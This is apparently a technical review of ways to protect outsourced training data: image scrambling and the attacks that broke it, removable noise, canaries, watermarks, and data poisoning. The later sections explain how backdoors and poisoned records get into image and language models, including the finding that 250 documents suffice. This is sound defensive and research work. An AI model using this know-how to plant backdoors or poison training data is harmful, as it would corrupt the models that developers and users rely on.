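Moving whole blocks around the image makes the scrambling harder to attack. Madono, Tanaka and colleagues (2020) added this step to Tanaka's method in *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network*. Encryption-then-Compression (EtC), a scheme from Hitoshi Kiya's group at Tokyo Metropolitan University, moves, rotates and flips blocks and changes their colours, but keeps the pixels inside each block together so that JPEG compression still works. Block scrambling reduces accuracy, as *Block Scrambling Image Encryption Used in Combination with Data Augmentation* (2021) acknowledges.

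Two members of the group, MaungMaung and Kiya (2023), later attacked EtC in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* by training image generators on pairs of ordinary and scrambled faces. They made the pairs with their own keys, since images scrambled with different keys look much alike to a neural network. Given a new scrambled face, the generator produced a plausible face that often had the right skin colour, gender or glasses. Software that answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each face was right 80.5% of the time on the better set of reconstructions and 91.7% on the originals. These figures make the attack look more successful than it was, because many of the features are rare and always guessing "no" would also score well. The attack never recovered the exact image, and it worked poorly on Tanaka's method and on Madono and colleagues'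 extension of it.

*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, April 2026) scrambles every image with a new key. The method shuffles the pixels within small sub-blocks, separately for each colour, and then swaps the colours. A vision transformer trained on these images learned to mark the road, cars and other objects in street scenes of 768 by 768 pixels. In the paper's set-up, the model's creator trains the model and uses the cloud only to run it, but a rented machine could train it in the same way.

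Hirose and colleagues did not run an attack, but their method leaks a small grey version of the picture. Shuffling the values in a sub-block does not change their average, so anyone can recover this version by replacing each sub-block with its average. The table compares the size of that picture with the model's accuracy. The overlap score divides the area that the prediction and the correct answer share by the area that either covers, averaged over the types of object.

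| Sub-block | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap score | Grey picture anyone can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrambling | 92.90% | 61.63% | The original is readable |
| 4 by 4 | 91.65% | 56.13% | 192 by 192 |
| 8 by 8 | 90.26% | 50.00% | 96 by 96 |
| 16 by 16 | 88.44% | 44.51% | 48 by 48 |

The smallest sub-blocks may hide a number plate, as Hirose and colleagues point out, but a 192 by 192 picture of a casting would show its shape and any large crack. The model becomes more accurate as this picture becomes sharper.

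*Beyond Classification*, an independent test of several of these methods by Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (August 2026), shows how much the results depend on the task. Models trained from scratch on the scrambled images could still sort animals into 15 classes far better than chance with every method. But Madono and colleagues' scheme made it much harder to estimate how far an image had been rotated, so the manufacturer could not rely on good classification results to judge whether a model could also locate a crack.

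Ranke and colleagues also cut scrambled images into pieces and trained a model to put the pieces back in order. The model did this well with some fixed-key methods, but its accuracy fell towards chance when they changed the key. It had learned patterns that came from the key. Ranke and colleagues warn that the usual measures of how different a scrambled image looks from the original do not show that the scrambling can resist attack.

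### Secret names for the classes

The manufacturer can disguise its labels much more easily. It replaces "crack", "pore" and "scratch" with secret codes, say 2, 0 and 1, and translates the model's answers back. The training software treats class names as arbitrary numbers, so accuracy and speed do not change.

Relabelling hides the names of the classes but not how many images each one has. If 55,000 images have code 1, 30,000 have code 0 and 15,000 have code 2, a competitor who knows that scratches are the most common fault can guess what the codes mean. The competitor can also see which images share a code, and can look at the images themselves if they are readable. The owner could split "scratch" into several codes to even out the counts, then add up the model's probabilities for those codes. But the trained model would constantly confuse those codes with each other, so the cloud company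 could tell which ones to merge.

Stronger encryption of the labels does not solve this. *EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) encrypts class labels with a public-key scheme and leaves the images unchanged. Each class keeps the first ciphertext computed for it, so images with the same label still have matching codes. EncryIP has a different aim, which is to stop people without a secret key from using a stolen model, since they could not decode its answers.

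### InstaHide and how it failed

Adding noise is another way to disguise images. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (Zhang, He and Lee, 2018) adds random noise to sensitive examples, or adds fake examples to hide facts about a whole group. It reports an accuracy loss below 5% and success against four known attacks. But those attacks extract information through a trained model, while a cloud company can look at the noisy images directly. Noise strong enough to stop a person from recognising an image also tends to stop the network from recognising it. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that increasing the noise on CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy from about 94% to about 10%.

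InstaHide uses other pictures as the noise. It mixes two private images, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with several public ones, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, taken for example from the web:

encoded image = *σ* ∘ (*λ*₁*x*₁ + *λ*₂*x*₂ + *λ*₃*p*₁ + … + *λ*ₖ*p*ₖ₋₂)

The weights *λ* are random and add up to 1. Pixel values can be positive or negative, and *σ* is a random pattern of +1 and −1 that flips the sign of about half of them. The symbol ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If four images have the values 0.8, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.6 at the same pixel and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mixture is 0.30, and the encoded value is either 0.30 or −0.30. InstaHide mixes the labels of the two private images with the same weights, and it encodes every image afresh for each pass over the data.

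Training on mixtures of six images gave 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training, and added less than 5% to the training time. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to search through combinations of public images, which would take around 10¹⁴ attempts even with four images per mixture. They also published a challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones.

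Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved it in under an hour:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant.
2. They trained a neural network on their own mixtures to recognise when two encoded images shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time.
3. They compared every pair of encoded images and sorted them into 100 groups, one for each private image. Each encoded image belonged to two groups.
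4. They read the weights from the mixed labels. A label of 0.4 "cat" and 0.3 "dog" gives both private weights directly.
5. For each pixel they now had 5,000 equations with 100 unknowns. They treated the public images as random noise and looked for the private values that fitted best.

The results were nearly identical to the private images. Adding more public images to each mixture helps the attacker, because their sum behaves more like random noise, which averages out.

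The manufacturer's dataset would be harder to attack this way. In the challenge, about 4% of pairs shared a private image. With 100,000 private images, the share would be about 0.004%, and a network that is wrong 9% of the time would produce thousands of false matches for every true one. But Carlini and colleagues also built an attack that needs only the public images and one encoding of each image. It guesses the signs, finds the public images that most resemble the mixture and subtracts them. In a test with 9,900 public images and four images per mixture, it identified all three public images in 69% of cases. The size of the private dataset does not affect this attack.

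### NeuraCrypt

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) replaced the simple mixing with a secret neural network. The owner fills the network with random weights, which serve as the key, and never trains it. The network turns each 16 by 16 patch of an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, adds a secret code for the patch's position and shuffles the patches differently for each image, but the labels stay public.

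On chest X-rays from one hospital, models trained on the encoded images and models trained on the originals both scored 80 on average, where 100 means always ranking a patient with the disease above one without it, and 50 is chance. But the encoded images are much larger. If each number takes 4 bytes, a 256 by 256 image becomes 2.1 MB, and the manufacturer would have to upload about 210 GB instead of 20 GB.

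Yala and colleagues proved perfect privacy for an ideal set of encoders that nobody can build in practice, and they stated that the proof does not cover NeuraCrypt itself. They tested NeuraCrypt with their own attacks, which failed, and published a challenge in which the attacker gets a set of original X-rays and their encodings in random order, and has to match each X-ray to its encoding.

In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine. They first trained a network to judge whether an encoded patch could come from a given original patch, using simple statistics such as the average and spread of the values. This gave a poor first matching. The position codes then helped them undo the shuffling, because encoded patches from the same position resemble each other. Each improvement in the matching made the next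 one easier.

Once most of the matches are right, the attacker can also train a copy of the secret network. The network's roughly 30 million weights serve as the key, and each encoded image supplies about half a million known values, so 60 matched images are enough. Yala and colleagues assumed that anyone with the secret network could easily recover the original images from their encodings. For the manufacturer, the danger is a labeller who kept copies of some images. The published attack had an original for every encoding, so it does not show how well a labeller with only a fraction of the originals would do.

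### What a learner can use, an attacker can use

These schemes failed in different ways, but Carlini, Deng and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any such encoding. Suppose the same encoded images are good enough to train classifiers for many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the part is cracked, whether the mark is long and whether it lies left of centre. An attacker can run all the classifiers on one encoded image and use the answers as a fingerprint. Twenty accurate answers, each dividing the images in half, have about a million possible combinations, enough to tell most of the manufacturer's 100,000 images apart. An attacker with two candidate photographs could then work out which one the owner had encoded.

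Researchers have proved that if an owner designs the encoding for only one question, either an attacker can still tell apart two images with the same label, or the encoded data already contains almost everything a near-perfect classifier would need. In the extreme case, the owner sends only the labels, having already solved the problem without the cloud.

The proofs concern whether an attacker can tell encoded images apart, so they do not rule out a scheme that prevents an attacker from reconstructing whole images. They do rule out a learnable encoding that protects data as well as MPC does. The proofs do not apply to FHE and MPC because the servers cannot read the model they train or its answers, whereas with a learnable encoding the cloud company can see that the model works.

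### Is it good enough against weak attackers?

Some designers claim less protection than the term "encryption" implies. Chang and Case quote Tanaka as saying that scrambled images are "not exactly encrypted although the perceptual information can be hidden". Madono and colleagues claim only "simple perceptual information hiding", and Huang and colleagues said InstaHide was not meant to match standard encryption.

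Scrambling works against a cloud technician who opens a few files out of curiosity, but encryption at rest already stops that technician from reading stored files, so scrambling helps only while the training job has the images in memory. An intruder who copies the scrambled dataset can work on it indefinitely. Chang and Case have published their attack software, as have Carlini and colleagues.

Scrambling may still hinder a competitor that wants to use the data. A model trained on scrambled images needs scrambled inputs, so a thief without the key gets a model that does not work on ordinary photographs. The manufacturer would probably benefit most from using scrambling inside a TEE, where it would be one more obstacle for an attacker who broke the hardware. This is worth considering only if the model loses little accuracy.

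### Text for language models

Huang and colleagues left text to future work, and Yala and colleagues expected NeuraCrypt to extend to it easily. For text, the nearest equivalent of shuffling pixels is renumbering the vocabulary. A language model receives each token as a number, so an owner can secretly swap the numbers and train from scratch exactly as before.

This is a substitution cipher, like those in newspaper puzzles. The most common number probably stands for a comma or "the", and the numbers that often follow it provide more clues. Fine-tuning an existing model this way is even less safe. The model stores a list of weights for every token, and the owner has to reorder these lists to match the new numbers. If the original model is public, the cloud company can compare the two versions and recover the whole vocabulary, much as it could with a vision transformer's first layer.

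### Questions to ask about a scheme

An owner considering one of these products should first ask for a formal definition of what an attacker cannot learn, and whether the proof covers the actual software or an idealised version. The owner should also ask whether the key changes for every record, since with a fixed key an attacker who knows one original image can use it to attack the others. Finally, someone other than the designers should have tried to break the product. None of this can be judged from high accuracy or from a scrambled picture that looks like static.

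| Scheme | Formal security definition | New key for each image | Attack by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | None | No | Chang and Case recovered images completely after choosing what to scramble |
| InstaHide | An argument that attacks are hard, without a proof for real photographs | Yes, and for each pass | Carlini and colleagues recovered near-identical images |
| NeuraCrypt | Yes, but the proof covers only an ideal version | No, only the order of the patches changes | Carlini and colleagues matched every image |
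| Hirose and colleagues | None | Yes | None in the paper, which also has no attack by the designers |

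## Preventing or proving unauthorised training on a copied dataset

A cloud company that decrypts the manufacturer's images to train one model can keep a copy and train another. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the company needs readable images to do the job. A consultant, a partner or the labelling contractor can do the same. A TEE prevents the second training run unless its hardware protection is broken, but on an ordinary rented machine only the contract forbids it. The manufacturer can also alter the images so that a copy is poor training data, or mark them so that it can later show that a rival's model was trained on them.

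### Noise that leaves a model nothing to learn

An unlearnable example is a training image with faint noise that keeps a network from learning what the image shows. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, adjusted the pixels to reduce it as well:

new pixel = old pixel − step size × sign of the loss's gradient for that pixel

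The noise changed each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. The method alternated between training a model and adjusting the noise until the model made almost no errors on the noisy images.

Suppose a model assigns the label "crack" a probability of 0.30 for an image of a cracked casting, so the loss is 1.20. If the noise raises that probability to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. The size of a training step depends on the gap between the probability and 1. The noise shrinks that gap from 0.70 to 0.01, so the image changes the weights only about a seventieth as much.

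Yu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Availability attacks create shortcuts* that a simple linear classifier can sort this kind of noise by label almost perfectly. A network can therefore predict the label from the noise without using the picture. New photographs lack this noise, so the network fails on them.

The noise cut a ResNet-18 image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. It worked almost as well against three other networks, so a thief would gain little by switching to a different one. When Huang and colleagues protected only 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.85%. Training on the unprotected 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the protected images added very little. A rival with plenty of its own casting photographs would likewise gain little from stolen protected ones, though it would still have a good model.

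### Noise that an authorised user can remove

The same noise would ruin the model that the manufacturer is paying for, so several groups have designed noise that a key holder can remove. In *Protect the Intellectual Property of Dataset against Unauthorized Use*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) first distort an image so that a network misreads it, then rearrange and adjust blocks of the original until it looks like the distorted version. They use AES to encrypt the instructions for reversing these changes and hide the encrypted instructions in the lowest bits of the pixels, where they barely affect the picture. A management platform holds the key and restores the images for authorised users.

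| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ten TinyImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.21% | 74.00% |
| Protected | 38.23% | 16.20% |
| Restored with the key | 85.86% | 73.20% |

The model still learned something from the protected CIFAR-10 images, since 38% is almost four times the score for guessing. Xue and colleagues used only ordinary training and did not test what a thief could achieve by trying to remove the distortion.

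Reversible noise does not prevent a second, unauthorised training run, because the cloud company needs the restored images for the first run and can keep them. Ordinary encryption protects better against a thief without the key, because the thief cannot see the images at all. Reversible noise is more useful when people need to look at the images but should not train on them. *Invertible Image Dataset Protection* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) and *DP2* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) both address the threat of dishonest employees. The manufacturer could also send protected images to its labelling contractor, but many methods compute the noise from the labels, which do not exist yet at that stage. The manufacturer would therefore need one of the newer methods that work without labels.

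Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, also plan for theft of the key. They put a hidden ownership mark in each image before adding the noise, so that the mark remains when someone removes the noise. In a simple combination, the noise damaged the mark and raised the share of misread bits from 0.39% to 7.51%, so they trained a second reader for images that still have the noise. The mark identifies a copied image file but does not show that someone trained a model on it.

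The scheme also uses the same noise for every image in a class, which makes the noise quick to remove. However, a labeller who kept one original photograph of a crack could subtract it from the protected version to get approximately the noise used on every crack image.

### Data that is good for only one task

*Task-Oriented Training Data Privacy Protection for Cloud-based Model Training* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes a method that suits outsourced training better because the cloud company never needs the original images. The owner adds noise that preserves what a network needs for the authorised task but misleads it on others. The noise also disguises the images, which scored 0.028 on a scale of similarity to the originals where 1 means identical. Wang and colleagues report that the noise prevented unauthorised training in every test and reduced accuracy on the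 authorised task by about 1.8%.

The manufacturer could use this to let a cloud company train a fault classifier but not a model that identifies which customer's part is pictured. *MTL-UE* (2025) has a similar aim for models that perform several tasks at once. It builds the noise from each task's labels, so the owner must anticipate which tasks to block. Neither method stops the cloud company from training a second fault classifier, the model a competitor would want most.

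### How a thief makes the images useful again

Once a dataset has been copied, its owner can't change the noise in that copy, but a thief can wait for better ways to remove it. Several removal methods already exist. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, defeated 12 protection methods with simple image compression, which restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73% on average. Compression discards small differences between pixels, including much of the noise. It might also blur a hairline crack, so a thief would have to compress casting images carefully.

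Adversarial training takes more computation because, before each training step, the software changes every image slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. The network can then no longer rely on faint patterns. Huang and colleagues found that this restored accuracy to 79% on their own protected images.

In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator to turn protected images back into originals, using pairs of the same picture with and without the protective noise. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 images protected with Huang and colleagues' noise.

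| What the thief does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trains normally | 23.79% |
| Uses adversarial training | 83.86% |
| Cleans the images with AVATAR, a generator trained on 50,000 originals | 88.46% |
| Cleans the images with BridgePure, trained on 500 pairs | 93.64% |
| Trains on the original images | 94.01% |

Some types of noise were harder to remove and required up to 4,000 pairs. Five hundred pairs would be half a percent of the manufacturer's dataset. A labeller who had kept that many originals could match them with their protected versions in a stolen copy. Anyone with the protection software and 500 similar photographs could also make the pairs.

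Thieves may not have to clean the images if they fine-tune an existing image model instead of training one from scratch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on images with Huang and colleagues' noise and reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% on clean images. With another type of noise, the model reached 82.72%, so that protection had almost no effect. A pretrained network can already detect useful shapes, so it relies less on the shortcut.

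Newer noise resists some of these methods. Li and colleagues trained theirs to pull a pretrained model towards wrong labels, which reduced accuracy to 14.40%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals. But the noise's effect can depend heavily on the model it was designed against. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), accuracy stayed at 28% when the thief started from exactly the expected weights and rose to 45% or more with others. An owner can't know which model a thief will use, or which cleaning method someone will publish next year. The noise may deter a casual copier, but a determined competitor will probably get most of the data's value.

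### Why an ordinary membership test proves little

If the manufacturer cannot prevent a second training run, it may want to prove that one took place. It might suspect that a rival's new fault classifier was trained on the manufacturer's images, while the rival says it took its own photographs, which trade-secret law allows.

The obvious approach is a membership inference test, which tries to determine from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) showed that such tests can work on models from commercial training services, including Google's and Amazon's. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. If the rival's classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on the manufacturer's dataset and 0.40 on photographs from last month, the gap looks suspicious.

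The rival could reply that the manufacturer has since changed its cameras, or that the older castings were easier to classify. To answer, the manufacturer would need the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a model that wasn't trained on the data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require retraining the rival's model many times without the disputed data, and the manufacturer doesn't know what else the rival trained on. Testing the model on other records it wasn't trained on doesn't help, because those records may differ from the disputed ones in ways that affect the loss.

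Similar images make the problem worse, and castings from the same type of mould look very much alike. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag records that merely resemble a training example, and described how an accused company could use this to discredit the evidence before a judge or jury.

### Holding back part of the dataset

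Dataset inference compares a model's behaviour on a whole collection with its behaviour on similar material that the owner never released. A newspaper might compare its published articles with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions differ from drafts, and that publication affects the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the rejected ones, because it would have been trained on reviews and fan pages.

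These objections are much weaker for a private dataset if the owner chooses at random what to hold back. The manufacturer could randomly select 10,000 of its images before the upload, keep them, and send the other 90,000. Later, it measures how much lower the suspect model's average loss is on the images it sent than on those it kept. It then repeats the comparison 999 times, each time randomly splitting all 100,000 images into new groups of 90,000 and 10,000. If the suspect model is independent of the original selection, the original split is one of 1,000 random splits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the largest difference.

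For this test, the manufacturer must hold back a tenth of its training data, and those images must never leak. The test also can't distinguish a copied dataset from a copied model, because a rival model trained on the outputs of the manufacturer's classifier could show the same difference.

### One canary among a thousand

A canary is a meaningless record that the owner adds to a dataset so that it can later check models for traces of that record. Suppose the manufacturer also has written inspection notes, which someone might use to train a language model. It generates 1,000 random reference codes of the same length and format, picks one at random to put in the notes, and keeps the other 999 secret.

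The manufacturer later measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the notes, its losses do not depend on which code the manufacturer drew. Some codes may still have lower losses than others, but the chance that the manufacturer drew the lowest-ranked one was only 1 in 1,000. More generally, the chance that the real code is among the first *k* of *N* candidates is at most *k*/*N*. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds whatever the model's training data and however it behaves, as long as the draw did not influence anything else the model was trained on. A reference code that no one quotes or discusses meets that condition.

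Several canaries make the evidence much stronger, provided that the manufacturer draws each one independently from its own list of 1,000. If three canaries all rank first, the chance of this happening with a model that wasn't trained on the copied data is 1 in 1,000³, or one in a billion. A model that was trained on it may have memorised only some of the canaries, and the calculation can allow for that. With ten canaries, the chances are as follows.

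| Canaries that rank first, out of ten | Chance for a model that never saw them |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | About 1 in 100 |
| At least 2 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| At least 3 | About 1 in 8 million |

One success among ten canaries is weaker evidence than a success when only one canary was used, because ten canaries give ten chances for a coincidence. Testing many suspect models weakens the evidence in the same way. If the manufacturer tries one canary on 100 innocent models, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them ranks it first.

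The manufacturer also has to prove that it didn't choose the canary after seeing the results. Before releasing the notes, it can deposit with a notary a single hash computed from the list, the chosen code and a long random number. The random number prevents anyone from finding the code by hashing all 1,000 candidates. The manufacturer can also give each plant, contractor and cloud company a different canary, so that a match identifies the copy that leaked. If a company had permission to train once, its authorised model will contain the canary too, so the evidence has to come from another model.

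An image classifier can't complete a reference code, but the manufacturer can run the same test with 1,000 random patterns. It adds one of them to the dataset with the label "pore" and later checks whether the suspect model gives "pore" a higher confidence score for that pattern than for the other 999. The manufacturer may have to add several copies of the pattern for the network to memorise it, and a thief who looks through the images could spot and delete them.

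### Marks spread through the whole dataset

A watermark is harder to delete because it consists of small changes to many records. Radioactive data is a watermark for images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before choosing a class. For each class, the owner picks a secret random direction in the space of those lists and alters the images in that class slightly so that their lists shift in that direction. When a classifier is trained on the altered images, its weights for each class tend to shift in the same direction.

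The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For unrelated directions, each a list of 512 numbers, it is usually within about 1/√512 = 0.044 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 between the owner's secret direction and the rival's classifier weights would be about 4.5 times that, and a value at least this high occurs by chance roughly 3 times in a million. The calculation is simplest when the owner can inspect the rival's weights and the rival started from the same public model.

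For text, the owner can use a secret number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then have a language model rewrite the documents with a slight preference for green words, which serves as a watermark. A model trained on the rewritten documents picks up some of that preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, the owner can detect it with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked.

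*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a related method in which the owner makes several watermarked rewordings of the content, releases one and keeps the others for comparison. Its tests used a language model with a billion weights and 6.7 billion tokens of training text. Each marked test set made up less than 0.001% of that text and appeared only once. A form of dataset inference found significant evidence of training on only two of the sets. Rewording suits exam questions and product descriptions better than poems or contracts, where the exact words matter.

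### Language models and evidence in court

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark a dataset without changing its visible text. The owner inserts sequences of invisible characters, which computers store but do not display. Each sequence consists of a cue followed by a reply. The owner later gives the suspect model text containing the cue and checks whether it produces the reply, then repeats this for comparison with sequences that were generated but never inserted. The test needs only the model's written answers.

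On two open models with about seven billion weights each, the method detected 96.7% of cases with no false alarms. The marks also survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training text. Li and colleagues assume, however, that the model developer doesn't deliberately try to remove the marks. A thief who suspects invisible characters can delete them all with a short script, so the method works best against companies that collect data carelessly.

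*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to canaries and to matched controls, using a standard test for a difference between two averages. The test needs these probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Its stated false-positive rate is only approximate when there are few canaries, whereas the ranking test's limit on that rate is exact.

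The lawsuits that Zhang and colleagues discuss mostly rely on extraction, in which the accuser gets the model to reproduce the disputed work. In New York Times v. OpenAI, the newspaper showed ChatGPT continuing passages from its articles. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence if the prompt is short and the output is long and unpredictable, because a model is unlikely to write the same sentences by chance. They are more sceptical of the evidence from authors who sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, because it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

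Li and colleagues are less confident about extraction, arguing that it is hard to achieve and has no controlled false-positive rate. They cite a 2025 analysis by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that advises against using such results in copyright litigation. A court doesn't need an exact probability to find three copied paragraphs convincing, but a short or common phrase proves little. The manufacturer can't use extraction against a fault classifier, which outputs labels rather than pictures, so it would have to rely on canaries, a watermark or the images it held back.

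### When the watermark is a backdoor

Some dataset watermarks are backdoors that the owner plants by poisoning its own data. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) describes one that leaves every label correct. The owner adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner, to some images of one class and distorts them slightly so that their normal features become less useful. A model trained on these images learns to associate the trigger with the class. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the trigger to other images and checks whether the model assigns them to that class. The owner should draw the trigger at random from a list, as with a canary, because some patterns might produce this result even in a model that wasn't trained on the dataset.

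The manufacturer's own model would learn the backdoor too if it trained on the marked images. If the trigger makes the model answer "scratch", anyone who knows the trigger, including an employee who helped design the watermark, could use it to get cracked parts past inspection. Marking images of cracks would be safer, because misuse would then lead the plant to scrap good parts instead of shipping dangerous ones. A trigger that the plant's cameras could never record would be safer still.

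A backdoor watermark also interferes with screening, the search for suspicious records before training. A good screening tool should flag the manufacturer's marked images, and the manufacturer will then be tempted to ignore its warnings. It would need to keep a signed list of the files it marked and investigate every other flagged image to avoid missing a real attack. A canary with a meaningless code is usually the better choice because it supports the same accusation without giving anyone a way to control the model.

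## How poisoned records get in and how few are needed

Training software learns from whatever the dataset contains, so an owner can plant a backdoor as a watermark, and anyone else who supplies or handles the records can plant one too. Just 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. For example, a competitor might bribe labellers to mislabel castings at random so that the manufacturer gives up on the project. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal this kind of attack, and an attacker who relies on wrong labels may need to mislabel a large percentage of the dataset.

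Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage in language models. They trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The relative increase was roughly

damage ≈ *C* × (poisoned share)^*a*

where *C* and *a* varied with the model's size and the length of training. If *a* were 1.5, an attacker with a tenth as much poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage. General damage therefore depends on the share of the data that the attacker controls, which favours owners of large datasets.

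Other attackers want the model to make one specific error. A supplier, for example, might want it to mistake cracks from one mould for scratches. If 400 of the manufacturer's 100,000 images show such cracks, the model could get all of them wrong and lose just 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. NIST points out that the number of poisoned records needed grows with the size of the targeted group, so this attack would also need few of them.

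A backdoor is even harder to notice, because ordinary test images rarely contain the trigger. The trigger can be a physical object. NIST cites researchers who used sunglasses and earrings to poison face-recognition systems, so a dab of blue paint on a casting is a realistic trigger.

Wang and Luan mention the subtler aim of making a model less sure of its answers without changing any labels. If the manufacturer sends every uncertain case to human inspectors, such an attack could overwhelm them while the accuracy figures still looked normal.

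### How the records get in

A bribed labeller can enter the wrong label. An attacker who controls the images but not the labels has to exploit the list of numbers that a network computes from each image. The attacker may be able to change a few photographs of scratches very slightly so that their lists resemble the list for one particular cracked casting. The labeller correctly marks these photographs as scratches, and the network learns to classify images with such lists as scratches, including the image of the cracked casting.

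Backdoors with correct labels typically need more poisoned records than those with wrong labels, according to NIST, but checking the labels will not find these backdoors. For text, an attack called Phantom Transfer uses records that look harmless even to someone searching for poison. An attacker can also insert new records with any content and labels.

| Entry point | Means | What the attacker might achieve |
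|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | Wrong labels | A backdoor that makes cracks with blue paint count as scratches |
| A plant, or the partner company that owns one | Altered images that the contractor labels correctly, or inserted images | One chosen error, such as missing the cracks from one mould |
| Web pictures of rare faults | Inserted images, with wrong labels if the manufacturer trusts the captions | General damage to the rare classes, or a backdoor |
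| Cloud storage, if an intruder can read and change the files | All three | Any of these aims |
| A public model that the manufacturer fine-tunes | Records that someone inserted into that model's original training data | A backdoor that was never in the manufacturer's own data |

The cloud company can also plant a backdoor without any poisoned records, by changing the training itself.

The manufacturer faces these risks again whenever it retrains the model on new images. All the real incidents that NIST lists involved models that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of learning from Twitter users, and spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter by sending millions of emails. An attacker who can watch a model in use can see what it already gets right and tailor the next batch of records accordingly.

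### Poison on the web

Web images are the easiest entry point for an outsider. Some large image datasets consist only of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a listed website's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different images there. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for about $60.

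An attacker can poison text data by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply that 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Automated posting makes that feasible, though Graf and colleagues did not test the attack on live websites, where spam protection might block many of the comments. Online advertisements did not work, because their text never appeared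 in what the crawler saved.

Some people are already trying to poison web data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project launched in January 2026 whose stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty code. Nobody has shown that it has harmed a model. Because the project aims at general damage, the faulty code would probably have to make up a substantial share of a model's training data, and AI companies may be able to filter it out.

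Interest in data poisoning has nevertheless grown. A Reddit community on the subject that started in January had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report falsely that President Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can repeat claims from current web pages, so this does not show that anyone had altered a model's training.

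### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as language models and their training sets grow. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need proportionally more poison.

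The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

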